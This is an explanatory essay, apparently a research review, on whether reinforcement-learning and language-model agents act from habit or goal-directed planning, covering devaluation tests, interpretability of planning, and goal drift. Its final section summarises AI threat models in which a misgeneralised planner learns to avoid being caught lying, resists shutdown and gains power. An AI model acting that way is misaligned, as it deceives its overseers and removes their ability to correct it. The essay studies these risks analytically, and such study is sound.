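Wan and colleagues think MuZero fails partly for the same reason as mb-1-c. MuZero searches ahead when it acts, but it relies on stored values at the end of the search and updates these only for situations it has visited.

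### Agents that remember too much or too little

Wan and colleagues also tested two neural-network agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. PlaNet searches for a good sequence of actions each time it has to act. DreamerV2 uses its world model mainly during training, when it learns a policy from imagined experience that the model generates, and it then acts by running that policy. Much like an agent trained with Dyna, it is model-based when it learns but closer to habitual when it acts.

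Both agents had to move the tip of a simulated arm to one of two targets, using only a small image of the scene. They learned to do this well in the first phase, but neither adapted when the reward at one target fell.

The cause was largely how both agents learned from past experience, which they store in a replay buffer and repeatedly sample for training. Unless the researchers altered the buffer, it still contained many memories of T1 being worth 4. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) report in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* that at the end of the second phase, DreamerV2's world model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, when the true value was 1. T2 was worth 2, so even a perfect planner using that prediction would have gone to T1.

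This resembles the rat that keeps working for pellets when full because it has only eaten them when hungry. Unlike the rat, DreamerV2 has had the relevant experience, since it has reached the devalued target many times, but it is still learning from older experiences as well.

Clearing the buffer when the reward changed let the model predict the right reward at T1, but the model lost its accuracy everywhere else and no longer predicted that T2 was better. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train only on new examples, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

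A medium-sized buffer did not solve this for long. In a small grid with only 256 possible states, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues found that some agents with large buffers came close to the best performance soon after the change. Their buffers then held enough new memories to correct the value of T1 and enough old ones to remember T2. Performance fell again as new memories of the zone around T1 pushed out the old ones.

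### Repairs and newer agents

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues fixed the problem by changing which memories the agent discards. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest memory when it is full, but theirs discards the oldest memory from the same neighbourhood as the new one. To determine which situations are neighbours, the agent first explores at random and learns which are only an action or so apart. When it finds a reward of 1 at T1, it eventually discards its memories of a reward of 4 there but keeps those of the rest of the environment.

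With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. On Mountain Car, the new buffer needed only about 30,000 memories, versus 4.5 million for the best ordinary one. The researchers did not change how PlaNet and DreamerV2 plan, so the earlier failures were mainly due to what the agents' world models had learned. But reaching a target in the arm task took only about 25 actions on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks may also require better planning. Their experiments did not cover changes in where actions lead.

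In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got agents to adapt faster by giving them separate reward predictors for different parts of the environment. When the agent receives a reward unlike any it has seen, it discards its stored experience of that part and retrains only the predictor responsible. The agents also adapted when the rewards were noisy and the zone around T1 became slippery.

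Both repairs show that neural-network agents can pass a test of this kind, but both were designed for local changes. Alver and colleagues' agents divided the environment by reward, which worked because the environment always had three parts: T1, T2 and everywhere else. An environment in which many things matter and their values change gradually would be harder to divide.

These experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and measured particular agents, so they don't establish how newer ones would score. DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, still trains its policy largely on imagined experience, typically looking 15 steps ahead. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the Dreamer family's world models as learning from batches drawn from a replay buffer, so old memories could still interfere with new ones.

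*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adds a way for DreamerV3 to detect unfamiliar conditions and automatically start further training. This suggests that researchers still don't expect the standard agent to cope with every change by itself. LoCA tests a different kind of adaptation, since it allows no further practice outside the zone around T1.

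### Planning that nobody built in

Training without a world model can also produce an agent that plans. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train a neural network on the two-step task. In this task, a planner and a cached learner respond differently to a reward that follows a rare transition. The network could carry information between trials in its internal activity. After the researchers stopped changing its connections, it still adjusted its choices to recent rewards as a planner would.

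Model-free training had in effect produced a second learning process inside the network. But this is only weak evidence that the network looks ahead. Akam and colleagues found that a habit based on hidden conditions can look like planning on such tasks.

To rule out a mere imitation of planning, researchers need to look inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban player. They say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to choose its actions. Their definition doesn't require an explicit world model, as definitions of planning usually do, so a model-free agent can qualify.

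To decode the plans, the researchers trained two kinds of classifier to make predictions about each of the 64 squares on the board. One kind predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. Both could also predict "never". The researchers trained the classifiers on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000.

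Bush and colleagues kept the classifiers very simple to make them less likely to solve the puzzle themselves. The smallest had 160 adjustable numbers and received only the network's activity at the position corresponding to one square. The classifiers still did far better than similar ones that received the board itself, so the network had evidently already done most of the computation needed to predict its actions from the board.

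The researchers then watched these predictions develop and saw the network extend its planned routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. The network also played better when it had extra time to compute before moving. This benefit appeared during training at about the same time as the internal plans, which makes it less likely that the plans were just a by-product of some other way of playing.

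The researchers could also steer the player by altering these plans. This matters because the classifiers alone could not rule out that the network contained information about its future moves without using it to choose them.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a Sokoban network trained with a model-free method plans. The network stores future moves in particular parts of its internal activity, called path channels. The connections between these channels represent how each move changes a position on the board. The network therefore contains part of a world model, although it was not trained to predict the next state.

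It uses these connections to extend a path one square at a time. If the path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal spreads back along it and erases the last few steps so that another route can take over. This is a form of backtracking, like returning to the last junction after following a route on a map to a dead end.

This work is much stronger evidence of planning than skilled play is, but it concerns small networks playing one game. The plans also all serve one purpose, getting boxes onto targets. Bush and colleagues' definition of planning does not require an agent to change course when its goal loses its value. If targets became worthless, the Sokoban network would have no obvious way to adjust without more training. An agent that plans every move can therefore still fail a devaluation test if its goal is as fixed as a habit.

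### Does a general agent need a world model?

The Sokoban network learned part of a world model because it was useful for one game. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must learn a world model if it can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals. The agent in the proof chooses each action based on the goal it has been given and what has happened so far. The result holds for any agent design and any training method.

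The proof assumes that the agent is good at goals with several steps, such as "go to the store room, then the workshop", and at either-or goals, such as "fix the machine or find an engineer". The number of steps in a goal is its depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance possible. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

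The environment must also have a finite number of situations, and the agent must be able to see which one it is in. It must be possible to get from any situation to any other. The probability of each result of an action can't change over time, and the agent's choices can't be random.

Richens and colleagues show that, under these assumptions, someone could recover the environment's probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a lever delivers a pellet with probability 0.9, and someone wants to learn this from an agent that knows how the lever works. They give the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can start by turning left and then get pellets from no more than k of its next 20 presses, or start by turning right and then get pellets from more than k.

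If k is 17, a good agent turns right, because the chance of more than 17 pellets is about 68%. If k is 18, it turns left, because the chance of more than 18 is only about 39%. Someone who knows only the agent's first moves can work out from the switch at 18 out of 20 that the probability is about 0.9, even though the agent has never stated a probability.

For each action, let P be the true probability that it leads to a particular situation, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

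|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P at 0.9 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most 0.1 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 21, and at most 0.01 for one that can handle goals of depth 2,001. Deeper goals therefore require a more accurate model. However, the model can still be inaccurate about rare events, because a small absolute error may be large compared with a very small probability.

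The result doesn't cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can choose perfectly when it must achieve each goal in its next step, yet its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities. They also tested a version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average.

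Cifuentes (2026) shows in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that the theorem also holds for agents that choose partly at random, as long as δ is less than one half, and for agents that can't observe the whole situation. Cifuentes also shows that the agent doesn't need to be good at every goal up to the required depth, because either-or goals with only two alternatives are enough.

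Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. Model-free training might still produce a general agent, but that agent would have learned a world model in the process, whether or not its developers built in a component for one.

### Having a model and planning with it

An agent can contain a world model in this sense without planning with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem covers what someone could work out from the agent's choices, but not how the agent makes them. For example, a much larger version of Shah's noughts-and-crosses table could list the best action for every combination of goal and history. Someone could use it to recover the probabilities of the environment, since it gives the same answers as a planner, even though the table never predicts anything when it supplies a move.

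Such a table would be impractical for a very general agent, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth. An agent that can handle most of them probably has to calculate at least some of its responses. This is an argument from efficiency, though, and the theorem doesn't prove it, because the proof needs only a small set of goals and an agent might be able to store its responses to those.

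The theorem also has limited bearing on the LoCA failures, because its world model predicts where actions lead and the agent is given its goals. In the standard LoCA test, actions lead to the same places before and after the change. The agent has to learn from experience that T1 is worth less, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because they mispredicted rewards. An agent that met Richens and colleagues' conditions would go to T2 if told to, but it could still overestimate T1 if it had to learn the rewards from its own experience.

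Bouton's findings suggest that habitual rats also have knowledge they don't use when they act. To find out whether an artificial agent uses a model to choose its actions, researchers would have to alter its internal predictions and see whether its actions change.

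## Are language-model agents habit-driven or goal-directed?

Language-model agents can work towards a goal over many steps, but also make mistakes that look like habits. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that would show whether their actions are habitual or goal-directed. A language model learns to predict the next word in large amounts of text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools or an environment, so that it can act, read the result and act again.

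### Why a devaluation test is harder to interpret here

A rat often has to eat a food again before it acts on the food's lower value, whereas an experimenter can tell a language model that the food is worthless. If the model then stops choosing the lever that delivers the food, it may have combined information about the lever with the food's new value, or it may have written what usually comes next in a text about worthless food.

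Schulz and Scheuber call this second possibility the extrapolation explanation. It is hard to rule out because models are trained on text describing psychology experiments and how people behaved in them. For example, an earlier study found that GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, and less anxious ones after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. The models correctly predicted the direction and size of both changes, so GPT-4 could have based its answers on training text about people.

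Early evidence of planning has the same weakness. In 2023, Binz and Schulz reported that GPT-3 showed signs of planning on a text version of the two-step task. But researchers had been writing about that task since 2011, so GPT-3 may have encountered it in training. Even an agent with no prior exposure to the task can imitate planning on it with the right habits.

A language model's past can affect its behavior through its context or its weights. The context is the text it is currently working from, including the record of its own actions. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training has set. An agent might repeat an action because the action appears 50 times earlier in the conversation, or because training has made it the likely response. Starting a new conversation clears the context but not the weights, so only a habit in the weights would last from one day to the next,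 as a rat's habit does.

An ordinary language model also has no known counterpart to the rat's dorsolateral striatum, a separate habit system that researchers could switch off.

### How fully models use their abilities

AI researchers often use "goal-directedness" in a different sense from psychologists. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define it as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

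GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is how well the model does on average, R₀ is how well random choices would do, and R* is how well the model would do if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random pairs average 15 cm, the model could average 18 cm if it made full use of its abilities, and its towers actually average 17.1 cm. Its score is then (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7.

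To estimate R*, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately. In the simulation, the model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong. They first recorded how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only task, then calculated how tall a tower it should be able to build with estimates that accurate. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height, or building the towers despite random errors and distracting text.

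Most of the eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tested in March and April 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without doing so. The length of the conversation did not explain the drop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell short of full use.

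This score does not show whether an agent is habit-driven or goal-directed. An agent following a well-practised habit could score 1, and a planner that saved time by measuring less could score lower. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. Everitt and colleagues point out that even the number of measurements can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour, because models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. They left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, so the results provide little evidence about later reasoning models.

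### A maze with a useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour and internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model received a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes.

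On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. A fixed tendency, such as going up and to the right, should have made some of these versions harder.

The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched it and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key 67.3% of the time.

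Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key works somewhat like the cue for a habit, except that the model learned the association by reading rather than by collecting keys. But when two routes are equally short, a goal-directed agent could also choose the one with the key, in case it proves useful. The detours in the maze without a door are better evidence of habit, because the model's input showed that there was nothing to unlock. A stricter test would be to penalize picking up the key and see whether the model still did it.

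The researchers also used classifiers to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. The classifiers identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, two of the four possible moves are often right in an open grid, so some of this agreement is probably chance.

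Another classifier correctly predicted the model's next move 66.5% of the time just after the model had reasoned about it, compared with 41.5% before. It correctly predicted five moves in a row 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline if the agent often walks in straight lines.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to steer the model by replacing parts of its internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. These early attempts were less successful than those of Bush and colleagues with their Sokoban player. They changed the model's moves only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer of the network at once, which is close to showing the model a different maze. The model seems to contain information about its route, but it is still unclear whether it uses that information to choose its moves.

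### Repeating what is already in the conversation

Some language models repeat an action just because they have taken it many times. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) tested Google's Gemma2 models on bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options and must learn which gives the highest reward. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to choose whichever action appeared most often in its context, even if that action's reward was low. The more often the action appeared, the more certain the model became. This resembles the value-free habits in Miller and colleagues' model.

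The 27-billion-parameter model avoided this mistake, but it settled too early on the best of the few options it had tried. Its choice still depended on reward, so this isn't a habit in the psychologist's sense. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found a similar problem in 7-billion-parameter models trained on bandit tasks. Training improved their overall results but also made them more likely to permanently abandon the best option. According to *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), early preferences tend to persist because new evidence has little influence on the model. A model that never retries an option can't learn that the option has improved, so poor exploration can look like habit.

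A long record of past actions can also make an agent drift from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. In one version, the agent's goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers then checked whether it returned to the emissions goal.

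The drift score was the fraction of its budget the agent spent on low-emission companies when that had been its goal from the start, minus the fraction it spent when it had first pursued profit. If the fractions were 80% and 60%, the score was 0.2. A separate score measured whether the agent failed to sell the stock it had bought for profit.

GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the hardest condition, however, it kept slightly too many of its old shares. Models generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right shares but kept more of the old ones after longer profit phases.

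To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length. This produced much less drift, so the distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, longer records caused more drift. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their earlier replies. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

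It is also uncertain whether these agents were acting from habit. The researchers combined the profit phase with messages urging the agent towards profit, then asked it to state its goal. GPT-4o mini named something close to profit in most runs. Its stated goal had changed along with its behaviour, which is closer to the goal perseveration that Sharp and colleagues found in people than to a rat's habit. However, the stated goal may itself have been a continuation of the text, so it is weak evidence of what controlled the agent's choices.

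More recent agents resist this kind of pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that they stick to their goal well in a similar trading simulation. But when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted, they often continue in the same direction. All these effects depend on the context, so starting a new conversation should remove them.

### Habits that training leaves behind

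Mistakes that come from the weights would recur in a new conversation. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) gave models primary-school problems with subtly changed conditions and found that the models often recited the solution to the familiar version. Adding examples to the prompt helped, but the models still scored more than 30 percentage points lower than on the original problems. This is like the professor who heads for his usual door although he knows it is closed. However, part of the gap may be because some altered problems are harder than the originals.

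Worked examples don't always make a model stick to one method. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) showed two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4o worked examples before asking them to solve mathematical problems. The examples improved the models' answers without changing how many steps the models took. The paper interprets the models' need for several steps as a sign of rigid thinking, but the models may need those steps to answer correctly.

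The best evidence so far comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. They took recordings of agents partway through household, science and shopping tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving everything else unchanged, including the agent's earlier actions. The model could then act or ask what the task was. The table gives the percentage of responses in which it acted.

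| Model | Household | Science | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |

Models generally acted more often when the next step was obvious, such as opening a safe after carrying a phone to it. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses in such situations, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose between objects or places.

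An agent's earlier actions can be clues to a missing goal, so an action they trigger may be goal-directed even though it resembles a habit. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey curtains. It noted that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that the user probably wanted grey, and bought them. The purchase was a risky guess based on reasoning about a goal.

Liu and colleagues ran a more informative test while fine-tuning models (training them further) on recordings of successful behaviour. At intervals, they replaced the original task with one that made the recorded next action wrong. For example, if the task changed from buying a blue item to buying a red one, a model that still selected blue was repeating the old action. In most settings, the models repeated the old action more often as training went on.

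The classic account of overtraining predicts roughly this result for rats. The result also seems to fit the repetition model of habit, because this kind of fine-tuning strengthens whatever action was recorded without rewarding the model for its outcome. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on only one small model, Qwen3-4B, which also repeated old actions more often after training.

Restating the task did not solve the problem. One model had learned to begin each response by repeating its instructions. It correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Like a rat that knows what a lever does but presses it out of habit, the model had the relevant information and did not use it to choose its action.

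Fine-tuning also reduced the models' attention, a measure of how much a network draws on each part of its input, to the task description. This is weaker evidence than the results from the changed tasks, because a model can also pick up information about its task from later text. Liu and colleagues then altered the training to penalise a model if changing the task began to have less effect on the probability it gave the recorded response. Qwen3-8B repeated old actions less, and its average success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Insensitivity to the task therefore depends at least partly on how developers train a model.

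This still isn't a devaluation test, because the task changed, not the value of its outcome. Fine-tuning might also have weakened the agents' general ability to follow instructions, which would make them repeat old actions even if they had not formed a habit.

### The devaluation experiment that Schulz and Scheuber propose

Schulz and Scheuber designed their experiment to find out when a machine can serve as a model of a human psychiatric process. They set three criteria. Researchers should compare the machine with an identical copy that did not have the experience, to show that the experience caused the change. They should rule out other explanations, especially extrapolation from text. The results should also fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies and found that none of the studies of machines trained on text had ruled out extrapolation.

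Their example is compulsive behaviour. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder learned to give the rewarded responses as well as other people did. But they knew less about which outcome each response earned, and they more often kept responding for outcomes they had learned were now worthless. Either weak goal-directed control or overly strong habits could explain this. De Wit and colleagues took their own failures to produce habits by overtraining as support for the explanation that goal-directed control is weak.

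The proposed comparison of two identical copies of an agent, one trained briefly and one at length, could separate these explanations. Researchers would reward both copies for particular responses to particular cues. They could then announce that the outcome had become worthless, or silently set the reward to zero in a separate phase, much as the LoCA test lowers a reward. If an agent kept responding in the test without feedback, the two explanations predict different results:

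| | Weak goal-directed control | Excessive habit |
|---|---|---|
| Which copy keeps responding? | Both, to a similar degree | Only the one with long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Yes |
| What happens after researchers silence the pathway from cue to response? | It keeps responding | It stops responding for the worthless outcome |

If both copies stopped responding, their actions would be goal-directed by the usual behavioural standard, but the copies might still have got the idea of stopping from text. To check this, Schulz and Scheuber would add a "told copy", the same agent before training, with a written account of the training in its context. If the told copy behaved like a trained one, the experiment could not distinguish the effects of training from those of reading about it. If it behaved differently, and had shown on another task that it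 could use such an account, training would probably have added something. Even then, reading about training may affect a model differently from going through it.

They would also ask models from other developers to predict the results in advance. These models might well predict that longer training produces a habit, because that claim appears in many texts. In that case, finding that result would not support the habit explanation.

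Silencing the pathway avoids the problem because it changes the network while the agent reads exactly the same text. A similar method helped with a decades-old dispute about learned helplessness, in which animals that have received inescapable shocks fail to escape later shocks that they could stop. Behaviour alone could not show whether these animals had learned to be passive, or whether passivity was their natural response and having control had taught other animals to overcome it. In 2005, Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats could stop the shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to turn it, but the next day they were as passive as rats that had never had control, which supported the idea that passivity is the natural response.

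No published test seems to combine all the parts of this experiment, but *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) reports a related test of the effect of control. In its first experiment, one copy of a language model earned a reward 90% of the time for a particular sequence of answers and 10% of the time for any other. A second, identical copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. ΔP, the measure used in the contingency tests, was 0.8 for the first copy and zero for the second.

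Schulz and Scheuber also describe a comparison of 16 pairs of copies. Both copies in each pair carried out the same actions, but only one had control, and that one later learned a new task faster in every pair. The results of a language model's own actions can therefore change how it learns later. But the experiment did not make an outcome worthless or include a told copy.

The main obstacle is silencing the pathway, because researchers must be able to tell the agent's habitual and goal-directed parts apart. Schulz and Scheuber say that current networks rarely allow this because their internal representations are entangled. Designers can, however, build the parts separately. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* describes an agent with a habit memory that suggests actions in response to cues, a controller that predicts consequences, and an arbiter that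 combines their scores. Researchers could silence the agent's habits by emptying that memory. But its designers drew the habits from a list of 571 and assigned their strengths, so the result would provide little evidence about whether training gives an ordinary language model habits.

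## Does planning make a misgeneralised goal more dangerous?

Planning probably does make a misgeneralised goal more dangerous, as long as the agent predicts the results of its actions accurately and sticks to its plans. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A planner uses a world model to evaluate actions, including actions it has never taken.
2. It can therefore get what it is after in a new situation, for example when something blocks the familiar route.
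3. Training may give it a value function that favours a proxy goal.
4. Its skill in new situations then serves the proxy goal.
5. An agent that runs a stored policy is more likely to break down in a new situation, or to repeat something it did in training.

If the robot that piles toys under the window could plan, for example, and its owners locked the room, it could work out that the key is in a drawer, let itself in and carry on. Some animals can also find new ways to reach a goal. The rats that had to solve a new puzzle every day to get cocaine could not have done so by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

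A stored policy can also serve the wrong goal, so whether planning makes a misgeneralised goal more dangerous depends mainly on whether planners can pursue it in more situations or by more harmful means.

### A planner guided by a learned value function

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021). He assumes that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the range of human mental abilities, from three parts that learn together. A world model predicts what would happen, a value function scores how desirable that would be, and a planner searches for plans that score well. Programmers write a fourth part, which calculates the reward, and the reward gradually adjusts the value function. Byrnes sees this design as a natural extension of agents like MuZero, and thinks the human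 brain works in much the same way.

In this design, the value function determines which plan the agent follows, and it can score anything the world model has a concept for. The reward calculation may register only whether someone has pressed a button, but the value function could also score an idea the programmers never considered, such as tampering with the button.

Byrnes originally wrote that the value function would differ from the reward function. A commenter pointed out, and Byrnes accepted, that the two should differ, because a correct value function predicts the total of later rewards, as in the Bellman equation. His worry is better described as a value function that predicts this total incorrectly.

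Byrnes gives several reasons to expect this. The same history of rewards can fit more than one value function, so an agent punished whenever someone catches it lying could learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. The learning process can also credit the wrong cause. He mentions the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was in love, but was coming down with flu. And the meaning of a goal can change as the agent's world model improves. An agent that wants to do what its programmer wants may later learn that people want contradictory things at different times.

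Planning makes these errors more serious because the same means serve many different goals, which is known as instrumental convergence. Suppose a programmer cares about climate change and builds an AGI to do what she wants. If the AGI comes to value solving climate change for its own sake, it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain more power. A planner can resist shutdown without the history of reinforcement that a habit would need, because it can predict that it can't solve climate change while it is off.

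In the comments, Byrnes contrasts this kind of planning with cached values. Someone may put on their shoes because they picture themselves eating candy ten minutes later. After many trips to the shop, they put the shoes on because their brain has stored the idea that something good will follow. He thinks the first kind of planning presents most of the existential risk. But he sees a continuum between the two, since a person can also plan to reach a situation that has a high cached value.

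Byrnes's argument that a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe depends on further assumptions, including that many groups can build such systems, that nobody has an easy, low-risk way to test a proposed fix, and that the system keeps learning after release. The commenter who had corrected him on the value function doubted the last assumption, because most current work trains systems before release. If the value function stopped changing at release, developers would at least have a fixed function to examine.

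### Working out an answer or recalling one

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge makes a similar distinction and draws a more specific conclusion about safety. A direct optimiser works out its answer when it is given the problem. An amortised optimiser uses a learned mapping from problems to answers, which takes a lot of training to acquire but little computation to use. A chess program that searches through possible moves needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, whereas an amortised one must learn from millions of games. In reinforcement learning, the distinction closely matches the one between model-based and model-free action selection.

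Millidge argues that a direct optimiser with enough computing power can behave in ways arbitrarily unlike anything it did before. He expects an amortised optimiser to stay near its previous behaviour, because it can only generalise from its training data. If those data contain little dangerous behaviour, more computing power should make the amortised optimiser safer by helping it match the data more closely. He concludes that amortised agents are "likely much safer overall", although they may misgeneralise by treating dangerous behaviour as more likely than it is in the data.

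However, an agent can stay near its previous behaviour and still not do what was intended. The robot that piles toys under the window after its owners have moved the box is doing exactly what it did in training. Millidge's argument is therefore better evidence that an amortised agent won't invent new ways to do harm than that its goal will be harmless.

An amortised system might also learn to search, which would make it a mesa-optimizer. Millidge thought this would be hard for a network that does a fixed amount of computation each time it runs. But he noted that a language model could get round the limit by writing text for its later steps to use, and saw written reasoning as a basic form of planning. This exception matters more now than it did in 2022, because developers have since trained language models to reason in writing and researchers have found planning inside networks that nobody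 designed to plan.

Most artificial planners already combine the two approaches. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses a learned policy to suggest promising moves and a learned value function to avoid searching to the end of the game. Millidge expects AGI to be a similar hybrid that relies mainly on amortised answers. He notes that people also tend to rely on such answers when they are distracted or the task is familiar.

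### CoinRun and the agent that ran past the coin

The best-known early experiment on goal misgeneralisation, which used a simple video game called CoinRun, is a problem for the claim that a stored policy breaks down in new situations. In CoinRun, the player starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents that saw only the pixels on the screen. The agents got 10 points for reaching the coin and no points for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

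The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this, so the coin must have had some influence on them. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed it much less often, and they improved further as that share increased.

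In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. After training with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a small area around the corner during training did not solve the problem. The mouse stopped relying on the cheese's usual position only when the area was quite large.

The CoinRun agents had two learned parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic's estimates helped train the actor. These estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agents ran straight through it all 114 times they reached it, although the critic's estimate was highest just in front of the wall.

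The actor had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. A planner that used this critic to judge its plans might have stopped there. The same training had produced two different proxies, and how the agent selected its actions determined which one governed its behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues trained these agents without a world model, and the agents' behaviour alone does not show whether "run right" was a habit or a goal. Either a stored tendency to move right and jump over obstacles or a plan to get as far right as possible would produce it. A more informative test would be a level in which the only route to the right-hand end begins with a long detour to the left. A planner should take the detour, whereas an agent with only a tendency to go right would probably get stuck.

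The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use can't settle this either. It counts an agent as goal-directed if a reward function explains the agent's path better than an arbitrary policy does. In a small grid, they applied it to an agent that always walked to where the goal had been during training, and found a 0.9999 probability that it was goal-directed. For an agent that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere, the probability was only 0.07. But an agent that had stored the correct move for every square would follow the same paths as the first agent and get the same probability.

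The experiment shows that an agent without a built-in planner can competently pursue a proxy goal through levels it has never seen. But apart from the position of the coin, the levels were of a familiar kind, and running right required only skills the agent had already practised. It did not have to work out a new means to an end.

### Goals that carry over to new objects

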